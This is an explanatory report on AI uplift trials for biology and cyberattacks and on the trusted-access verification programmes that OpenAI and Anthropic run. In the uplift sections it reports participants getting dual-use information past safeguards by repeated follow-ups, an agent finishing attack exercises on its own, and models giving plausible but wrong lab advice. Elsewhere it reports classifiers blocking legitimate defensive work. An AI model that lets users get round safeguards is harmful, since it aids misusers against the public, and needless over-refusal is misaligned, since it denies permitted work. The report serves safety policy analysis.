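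### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Better models might not change much if the participants were limited by their practical skill, but they could change a great deal if the models gave the participants bad advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to use, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them succeeded at the task, so the problem seems to lie in the lab work.

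But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the model group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose an unsuitable method for joining the pieces. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among all 56.

The people with workable plans may also have been better at bench work, so the others might not have reached 41% even with good advice. Still, the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice at this stage. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told reporters that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

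Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The team expects a new trial to find more uplift. Nobody has run one yet, but the prediction weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as evidence of a lasting barrier.

Language models help novices more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological training difficult questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With language models from roughly the same period as Active Site's, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed this comparison.

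The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices were failing to use good advice that the models could give. The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 can't be attributed entirely to bench skill, because the two studies set different tasks and measured success differently. But it is large enough to suggest that test scores overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

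This study is better evidence than the laboratory trial of how much help remains despite safeguards, because its models had them. Even so, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. That figure is self-reported, some participants had experience in testing language models, and developers have since added much stricter classifiers for biology. Still, the result suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 left most of the help in place.

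Greater uplift doesn't translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. Few people want to cause an outbreak, and those who do face other obstacles. But forecasts on this subject have been poor so far. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of Active Site's model group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

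### Computer attacks

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory skill or biological materials, so information alone should help an attacker more in cybersecurity than in biology. But the first large trial found little uplift from AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which was run at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half of the participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

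Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of these estimates weren't statistically significant. The novices benefited most on the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

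At least some safeguards were working in this trial. Half of the participants with access to models encountered a refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals seem mainly to have slowed people down.

The result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. Using publicly available models from April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas many of the human participants had failed after eight hours with a chatbot. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. All the challenges together cost less than $20.

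This test measured the model's ability and had no control group, so it isn't strictly an uplift trial. The targets were also undefended exercises. Security students routinely practise on challenges like these, so helping with them is reasonable, and a model that does so might still refuse to attack a company's live network. Sperisen and colleagues add that defenders benefit from the same models, which a test of attacks alone can't show.

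Even with those qualifications, the comparison shows a gap in the theory. Information leakage measures how much a person learns from a model's replies, but someone who tells an AI agent to break into a server may get in without learning anything. Even a strict limit on leakage could allow most of this kind of help, so developers of agents also have to consider what the model does for a user.

### What can make the help smaller

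Shared knowledge makes some help to misusers unavoidable as long as the model remains useful for work that overlaps with misuse, but this argument can't be used to estimate how much help they get. The trials suggest that the amount varies widely with the task, the user and the model, and that a measurement can become outdated in less than a year. Measuring how much help a model's safeguards remove would require comparing people using the same model with and without its full safeguards, and none of the trials did this.

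In the randomised-response example, honest users lose 90% of the model's value because the system treats them exactly as it treats misusers. The general bound likewise applies to a legitimate learner who has to use the mechanism built to stop misusers. A developer with reliable evidence about who is asking could improve the trade-off by keeping the strict limit for strangers and relaxing it for people with a good reason to ask.

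Suppose that 80% of the legitimate users of a sensitive capability can prove who they are and what they do. If they always get the real reply, and everyone else gets it 10% of the time, legitimate users as a whole keep

> 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 82%

of the model's value, compared with 10% when everyone faces the same limit. A misuser without a convincing credential learns no more than before.

Knowing who is asking would also make a limit on total leakage easier to enforce, because the developer must know which questions came from the same person to count them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov and colleagues) had already argued that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, and use access controls and monitoring where a check on the text can't give a guarantee. The gain disappears if misusers can pass the access checks too. A misuser who got into the trusted 80% would receive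 the real reply every time, ten times as often as under the original limit.

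## How trusted access works

To give sensitive answers only to people with a good reason to ask, a developer has to decide which topics are sensitive, what proof each one requires, and what happens to users without that proof. Wybitul's 2025 paper sketches a system for making these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built real systems that resemble his design in some respects but are much messier.

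### Wybitul's design

Wybitul first groups sensitive topics into content categories by field and risk. In his biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, but users need to pass an identity check for CRISPR gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate for information about the features of viral surface proteins.

Existing rules in biology mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for this purpose. Working with a dangerous pathogen takes several kinds of knowledge, such as how to purify a sample or operate specialized equipment, and much of it is also used in harmless research. Wybitul proposes that experts rate each component separately by how often it enables harmful work and how often it enables harmless work. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists both controlled chemicals and their precursors, so such a breakdown is at least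 sometimes possible. He accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of components that harmless work also requires.

Each category has its own verification requirement. For moderate risks, a developer could use a commercial identity service or ORCID, a registry of researchers, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. This check would mainly leave a record for investigators and deter misusers who don't want to leave one. Wybitul doesn't expect it to screen out many people. For high risks, he would rely on existing certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens.

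While the model writes a reply, the system classifies the text and checks whether the user has clearance for that category. If not, the system refuses a reply that clearly belongs to a restricted category and tells the user which verification would unlock it. In a borderline case, the system could let the model finish but keep a more detailed log and run another safety review before the user sees anything. Users who repeatedly trigger these restrictions could face tighter ones.

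A developer can use trusted access to provide answers that it now refuses to give, or to require a check for answers that it now gives without one. The first use can't make honest users worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can decline it and get the same refusal as before. The second makes honest users worse off even if the system works perfectly, because they have to pass a check for answers they used to get without one.

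Wybitul argues that the burden of locking could still be acceptable, using a hypothetical, very crude system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. He estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers refused by mistake.

A small share of queries can still affect a large share of users. If pathogen questions were spread evenly across users, someone who sent 100 queries would have a 57% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.9915^100). But the questions must cluster among specialists, who would verify their identity once and continue. A parent with a single question about a child's infection probably wouldn't submit a passport to get an answer.

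The design is untested, and Wybitul raises two problems that testing the software wouldn't solve. A system that links real names to sensitive questions creates records that someone could leak or use for surveillance. Some countries also don't issue the certificates the system would require, so he suggests that developers approve researchers there manually until local authorities can help.

### Three ways to build it

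Wybitul's first option is the one he considers robust but impractical: a separate model for each level of clearance.

Wybitul's own proposal is a single model with expert modules. When the model starts to answer a virology question, for example, it activates its virology module. A mechanism outside the model detects the activation, looks up the user's clearance in a database, and either stops the model or lets it continue. Someone who avoided the check by keeping the module from activating would also lose the knowledge stored in it. The idea was purely theoretical in 2025, but Roland and colleagues have since tested part of it on small modular models.

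The third option keeps one ordinary model and adjusts the classifiers around it for each user. The classifiers have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and they can miss things.

Google DeepMind proposed in April 2025 that a system should check permission only when a request calls on a restricted capability. Most people would then never face a check. Expert modules suit this approach particularly well because a module's activation signals that a check is due. If a classifier triggers the check instead, the check is only as reliable as the classifier.

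OpenAI and Anthropic use the first and third options. OpenAI loosens its classifiers for some vetted users and gives others a differently trained model. Anthropic mostly sells one model under two names, with different classifiers for each.

### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable security model at the time. It expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its tools first. Research teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only part of the programme. OpenAI still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

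In April OpenAI added a dedicated security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with two access tiers in its Daybreak programme (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

The tiers loosen different layers of protection. Daybreak Blue removed the outer classifiers that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but left the model's own refusal training in place. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI compared them on advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or getting around a login:

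| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here, because Sol itself still refused. For milder work Blue can make nearly all the difference, as it did for Astra on defensive proof-of-concept tasks. So a defender who analyses malware mainly needs the classifiers out of the way, while someone who breaks into networks for a living needs a model with different training. (These are OpenAI's own tests, and the one in the table measures whether a model responds to the request, not whether its exploit works.)

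The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than Sol on one test, which required models to find vulnerabilities and write a good report on them. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

When Astra arrived in September, OpenAI first limited its full security functions to a small group of testers. The rules that followed were stricter than those for Sol. According to OpenAI's help page in late November, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on Astra only inside an organisation that also has approval for Daybreak Red. An independent researcher with Blue gets the same safeguards on Astra as the general public, so Astra's high completion rate under Blue doesn't apply to them. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even a Blue user inside such an organisation gets standard safeguards, and reducing refusals requires Red to be switched on for the request. The same verification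 gives less access as the models become more dangerous, which makes sense but must be confusing for anyone who expects a tier's permissions to be fixed.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced another specialised model on 5 November, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that a researcher sets. Organisations approved for Red must apply separately to use it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, said that the launch came with extra identity and account checks, and that the model contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI said that Daybreak included thousands of security professionals.

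### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic started with a much smaller group and chose the members itself. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a few firms its unreleased Claude Mythos model to prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The aim was to let the makers of critical software find and fix flaws before attackers got models of similar ability.

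Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported on 2 June that the new participants included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The release can be reconciled with that statement because Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's classifiers gave up a lot of precision by diverting much harmless work to Opus. Anthropic gave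 only Glasswing members access to Mythos 5.

Glasswing also depended on the US government's approval. The June order forced Anthropic to suspend both models, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved the move.

Anthropic had a separate program for everyone else, the Cyber Verification Program. It was free, and anyone with a paid account and legitimate security work could apply, but it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. An applicant later published the acceptance e-mail from early September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). It says that Claude will no longer block basic penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), red teaming and bug-bounty work by default, and that the approval covers only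 one Anthropic organisation account.

In October Anthropic merged the two routes. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing Glasswing members move to the top tier and don't need new approval for current models. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the programme in November.

### What each tier allows

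The following table summarises the cyber tiers in late November and early December 2026, based on OpenAI's help page and the later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What it unlocks | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Identity, intended use, risk, value to wider security | Malware analysis, incident response, code review and patch testing with fewer refusals on some models | Testing without permission; passing access to customers |
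| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same factors, for more advanced work | GPT-5.6 Cyber; fewer refusals on Astra models; advanced authorised testing | As for Blue |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | Separate approval and a verified security set-up | GPT-6 Cyber | As for Blue |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, description of the work, basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Offensive work reserved for higher tiers; activities banned in every tier |
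| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of real testing work, stricter security controls, staff background checks | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Testing of critical infrastructure; activities banned in every tier |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; authority to test critical systems | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Activities banned in every tier |

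Anthropic bans some uses at every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. These bans rule out some work that legitimate testers might want to do. For example, a company may want to know whether its website would survive a denial-of-service attack, but it can't use Claude to find out, even after proving its identity.

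Verification for one subject also doesn't carry over to another. A power company with Specialized Access faces the same biology safeguards as any other user of the model, because Anthropic adjusts only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's categories are similar to Wybitul's content categories but much broader. He wanted experts to decide on each component of a subject, while a tier in either programme covers a whole profession's work.

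An organisation's access tier depends mostly on the kind of work it does, not on its size or importance. Running a power station, for instance, doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, since they protect their systems and don't normally attack them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that some safeguards stay active for approved users and sometimes block permitted work. OpenAI asks users to report clearly defensive requests that are blocked, and Anthropic says it is still refining its safeguards to reduce false alarms across the tiers.

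### From the application form to withdrawal

An imaginary ten-person firm, whose clients pay it to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, wants Red Team Access to Claude. Anthropic describes most of what happens next.

An owner or administrator of the firm's account applies through an online portal. That person needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its work.

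It then has to show that it tests security for a living. A well-known firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A firm without any of these can still qualify if it has all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- two or more testers with recognised certificates in offensive security
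- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a public register. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The firm also attests to its own security controls, including login methods that resist phishing, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software can enforce a few of these, and it keeps a workspace (a separately managed part of an account) inactive until the settings meet the requirements. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies mostly on the firm's word.

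In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December, its target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though it warned that high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. An applicant who already qualifies for a lower tier gets access to it during the review.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee approval. According to the October version of Anthropic's page, the company may turn an organisation away because its main business falls outside defence or because Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone might divert the capabilities and whether local law could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These reasons concern what might happen to the access after approval, which an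 identity check wouldn't reveal, and don't imply that the applicant is dishonest.

If the firm is accepted, its testers can use the new access only after an administrator assigns it to a workspace and adds them. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 people. If an organisation exceeds 75, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. A firm of ten won't reach the limit, but a large company has a reason to keep its list short.

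The firm still can't use Claude's loosened safeguards in its work for clients. The first approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting, so a firm that tests other people's networks needs a second approval for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide on these requests in about a week. Under the usual arrangement, clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never give the model instructions or see its raw output.

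The checks continue after approval. Data from Mythos models is kept for 30 days by default, and the programme normally requires that people can review what the automated monitoring flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid having their data stored. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove an organisation for serving customers without approval. A firm whose application is rejected can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

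OpenAI's process is similar but less fully described. Applicants may have to explain their organisation, its security skills and their planned work, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Individuals in Daybreak have had to use hardware security keys since September, which makes approved accounts harder to hijack. As with Claude, an administrator has to turn the access on. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user then has a switch that is off by default, so a programmer can ask for fewer refusals only when a task needs them. This reduces how long the model runs with weaker safeguards. It is fairly close to DeepMind's idea of checking permission at the moment of use, except that the user decides when to relax the safeguards.

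Neither company says on its help page what share of applications it approves, how it weighs one piece of evidence against another, or how often it has withdrawn access.

### Receiving the result without the model

A hospital's security team may want the benefits of a strong model without going through the trusted access process. Developers can serve such users through products and service firms that don't give them direct access to the model.

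Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a patch or a security alert. Since August, for example, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code. The tool returns each suspected flaw with a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve. Customers can't ask Mythos for an exploit, and they fix the code interactively with whichever models their organisation could already use.

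This tool combines trusted access with restricted output. The restriction is looser than limiting the model to a set of approved outputs, because the model still writes text that nobody has checked in advance. An attacker who managed to scan someone else's code could also learn from the description of a flaw where to find it. But users can't ask the tool follow-up questions that might help them turn the flaw into an attack.

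OpenAI similarly lets partner security companies use restricted models in their work for clients. OpenAI says this access doesn't pass to the client. The partner and client agree on the limits of each job, and the partner's experts review the findings before anyone acts on them. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include identity checks, logging and human oversight.

Products are harder to approve than services because the customer operates them. In October Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for products that use its models with loosened safeguards. By December it was accepting applications for defensive tools whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, if data retention was on. It still wasn't accepting applications for products in which customers write their own prompts. Such a product could give customers Anthropic hasn't vetted nearly the same access as the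 company that applied.

### Biology

Access programmes in biology put much more weight on institutions. An individual researcher can get Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, but OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations only. Approved organisations can use the company's mainline models for legitimate biological work. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, which is part of its most capable group of biology models and is meant for frontier life sciences research.

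An applicant has to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research also has to fit the institution's mission, so OpenAI can judge the stated purpose against something other than the applicant's word. A vaccine company that wants to study immune responses would easily meet this requirement, whereas a furniture company would have to explain why it was making the same request.

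The institution must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. If it suspects unauthorised access or misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end the access without a refund. Most customers also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of their access.

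OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers an institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before allowing it to use a less restricted version of its services. The company calls its approach conservative and acknowledges that the standard safeguards hinder some researchers doing beneficial work.

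A developer that vets an individual learns who that person is and perhaps whether they have a record of relevant work. An institution can offer safeguards that a person working alone can't, such as a biosafety committee, colleagues who might notice something odd, and assets it could lose in a lawsuit. One review of an institution can also cover hundreds of scientists. But the employer then does much of the checking, and the developer may know very little about the scientist asking the question.

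There is some reason to treat cybersecurity and biology differently here. Independent researchers and volunteers do a lot of useful security work from home, and a cyber programme that excluded them would miss many of the people it was meant to help. Laboratory work on dangerous organisms normally happens inside an institution. This reasoning is weaker for computational biology, which a student can do on a laptop. That student has no obvious way into OpenAI's programme except through a university.

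Anthropic's biology programme developed more slowly than its cyber one. In June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company planned to give selected researchers a version of Fable 5 that lacked its biology and chemistry safeguards but kept its cyber restrictions. By September this had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs described as invitation-only. In late November Anthropic said researchers could apply, and it was offering Mythos 5.2 to life scientists it had vetted.

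How much a scientist gains from approval depends on their work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which AI agents carry out scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. They are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most researchers would hardly notice this difference. It might be much larger for a researcher who designs proteins, but Anthropic published only Mythos 5.2's score (85.1%) on the protein design test.

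## What a credential can and cannot prove

A credential is a claim about a user, such as their identity or employer, that someone other than the user can confirm. Trusted access programmes ask for several. Suppose a security tester, Maria, applies to use a less restricted model. She gives her name, says she works for a small testing firm, lists her certificates, and says that a bank has hired the firm to attack its website. She also promises to report what she finds only to the bank. The bank can confirm that it hired the firm, but nobody can confirm that Maria will keep her promise.

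### Five claims and who can confirm them

| Claim | Who could confirm it | How | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A government, or a service that checks government documents | Photo ID matched to a live selfie | What this person will do |
| Employer | The employer, or a company register | Work e-mail address, staff page, a call to the firm's listed number | Whether she is acting for the firm |
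| Qualification | The body that issued the certificate | Public directory of holders, record of published work | Whether she uses her skill honestly |
| Authorisation | The owner of the system, or the authority that licenses the material | Signed permission naming the target and dates, or a permit | What she does with the results |
| Intention | Nobody | Only indirect signs, such as whether her requests fit the job | Most of it |

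Even identity is hard to confirm. In *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) describe the experience of IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, in writing standard forms for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Companies commonly check names against government watchlists, but most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and different people can share a name. Checking that an e-mail address matches an institution is also unreliable, because researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work at a well-known university.

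An employer can vouch for someone the developer has never met. According to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience verifies the individual's identity and the institution's legitimacy. The company then trusts the individual largely because it trusts the institution.

Qualifications are awkward evidence because misuse also takes skill. Maria's certificates make it less likely that she is a random impostor, but they also show that she could break into a bank. If she does mean harm, a capable model is probably more dangerous in her hands than in a beginner's.

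Authorisation to test a named target is the closest thing to intention that a developer can check. Anthropic asks red teams (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Because this confirmation comes from the team itself, a developer could also ask the systems' owner directly, then limit the model's tools to the approved target. If Maria targeted a different bank, the developer could stop her without guessing her motives.

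This works less well in biology. A bank can make an attack on its own website legitimate by consenting to it, but nobody can consent to a pandemic on everyone else's behalf. A permit to handle a pathogen shows that a regulator approved of the laboratory, but the permit holder could use the same knowledge for legitimate work or to do harm. Carter and colleagues note that even detailed approvals don't list every person on a project or every sequence they might need. Many honest scientists also have no approval to show. When an early draft of the IBBIS form required sign-off from established institutions, reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process.

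### Why a stated purpose tells a developer so little

DNA suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers who must say what an order is for often write only "research purposes". Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, because it takes no effort to make and the listener can't check it.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants to guess correctly, but the sender wants the guess to be too high by an amount *b*. If *b* is small, the sender can credibly indicate a rough range. As *b* grows, the ranges get wider, and once *b* reaches 1/4 the sender can convey nothing.

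Applicants for access are in a worse position than that sender, because honest users and misusers want exactly the same decision. If applications that mentioned vaccine research got approved more often, misusers would start mentioning vaccine research. Once both groups make a statement equally often, it has no value as evidence:

> P(statement | honest) = P(statement | misuser)

A few misusers will announce a harmful plan, so it is still worth asking applicants what they intend to do. A developer can also make lying riskier. OpenAI treats false information in an application for its biology programme as a material breach of contract. The breach matters to a university with assets and a reputation to protect, but it hardly affects someone who applied under a false name.

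Asking for more detail helps somewhat, because an impostor has to know enough to make the story consistent. But the reviewer has to know enough to notice when it isn't. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several different pathogens and came away with "new appreciation for the other side". Language models presumably make impostors harder to spot, since they can write a plausible research plan for anyone.

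### When a check separates the two groups

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly action can convey information that a statement can't. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2.

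Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Meeting it costs the more productive workers *y*/2 and the less productive ones *y*. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet the requirement.

The same reasoning applies to access. Let *c* be what it costs someone to pass a check, including time, money and the risk of being caught, and let *v* be what access is worth to them. A check separates the groups when

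> *c*_honest < *v*_honest
>
> *c*_misuser > *v*_misuser

A fixed check weakens as the capability it protects grows more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check costs an honest tester $200 in time and paperwork and a misuser $6,000, mostly from the risk of prosecution. If access is worth $5,000 to the tester and $3,000 to the misuser, only the tester applies. If the developer then releases a model that is much better at finding flaws, and access becomes worth $10,000 to the misuser, the misuser has a reason to apply too.

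The developer could respond with a check twice as demanding, which would cost the tester $400 and the misuser $12,000. This has a limit. If passing costs a misuser *k* times what it costs an honest user, the honest user's cost has to satisfy

> *v*_misuser ÷ *k* < *c*_honest < *v*_honest

With *k* = 30, as in the example, a wide range of checks would deter the misuser but not the honest tester. With *k* = 2, a check would have to cost the tester more than $5,000 to deter the misuser. That is more than access is worth to the tester, so no check could separate them. A developer should therefore look for evidence that is cheap for honest users and expensive to fake. Longer application forms mostly raise the cost for everybody.

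Honest users also differ in how much they value access. A student who values it at $300 would drop out if the cost rose to $400. Credential requirements are also less of an obstacle to some misusers than to others. A government can issue a genuine passport in any name, and someone who expects to die in an attack may not care about leaving a record.

When people can withhold a document but not forge it, withholding it can also be informative. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that honest disclosure by some people can pressure the rest to disclose. Suppose ten sellers have goods with qualities from 1 to 10. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so sellers with qualities of 6 and above prove theirs. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has a quality of 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the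 worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

US health officials used a similar idea in their 2023 guidance on synthetic DNA. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance recommends that customers declare potentially dangerous sequences in an order and supply evidence of their legitimacy unprompted. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that this is meant to save suppliers some of the follow-up work. Many commenters on the guidance said that having experts review false alarms by hand was the greatest cost of screening.

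Anyone who treats a missing credential as a sign of bad intent will turn away many honest customers who can't get one, such as researchers in countries that don't issue them. A missing credential would be suspicious if every honest customer could easily provide one.

### Three checks on a million applicants

Bayes' rule puts a number on what a check achieves. To update the odds that an applicant is a misuser, multiply them by how much more often misusers pass than honest users do:

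> odds after = odds before × P(pass | misuser) ÷ P(pass | honest)

The following figures are invented. Of 1,000,000 applicants, 1,000 are misusers. All applicants can state an acceptable purpose. An identity check passes 90% of honest users and 50% of misusers, because some misusers have false papers or don't mind giving their real names. Among honest users, 30% hold a professional licence, compared with 0.5% of misusers.

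| Check | Honest users admitted | Misusers admitted | Misusers among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Identity check | 899,100 | 500 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| Licence | 299,700 | 5 | about 1 in 60,000 |

The identity check cuts the share of misusers among the people admitted by less than half, because it also turns away some honest users. The licence requirement cuts that share by a factor of 60 but excludes 70% of the people the programme is supposed to help.

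Accepting other kinds of evidence can let many of them in. Suppose accepting confirmation from an employer would admit a further 40% of the honest users and 1% of the misusers. The programme would then admit 699,300 honest users and 15 misusers, or about 1 misuser in 47,000. That ratio is slightly worse than with the licence alone, but the programme would admit more than twice as many honest users. Anthropic takes this approach in its lists of alternative proofs for testing firms. IBBIS does the same in its form, where customers without formal approval are asked for at least two other signs that their institution is legitimate.

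Requiring an identity check as well as a licence adds little, because anyone who holds a real licence can almost certainly pass an identity check. If the two checks were independent, requiring both would reduce the share of misusers to about 1 in 108,000.

Failing a check is poor evidence against someone, for the same reason that a classifier's flag is. In the example, about 700,000 applicants don't have the licence, and only about 1 in 700 of them is a misuser. The developer can reasonably deny them access to the most dangerous capabilities, but has no grounds for treating them as suspects.

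Nobody knows what share of misusers pass a credential check, because a developer learns about the ones it admitted only if it catches them. The best available evidence comes from an older industry with the same problem.

### How DNA suppliers check their customers

DNA-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Some orders contain sequences of concern, which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Screening State of Play*, which is based on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field, describes the usual screening procedure. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they belong to a trusted organisation, while software compares the order with known dangerous sequences. If there is a match, an employee reviews it and follows up with the customer, for example to confirm that they have a legitimate use and can handle the material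 safely.

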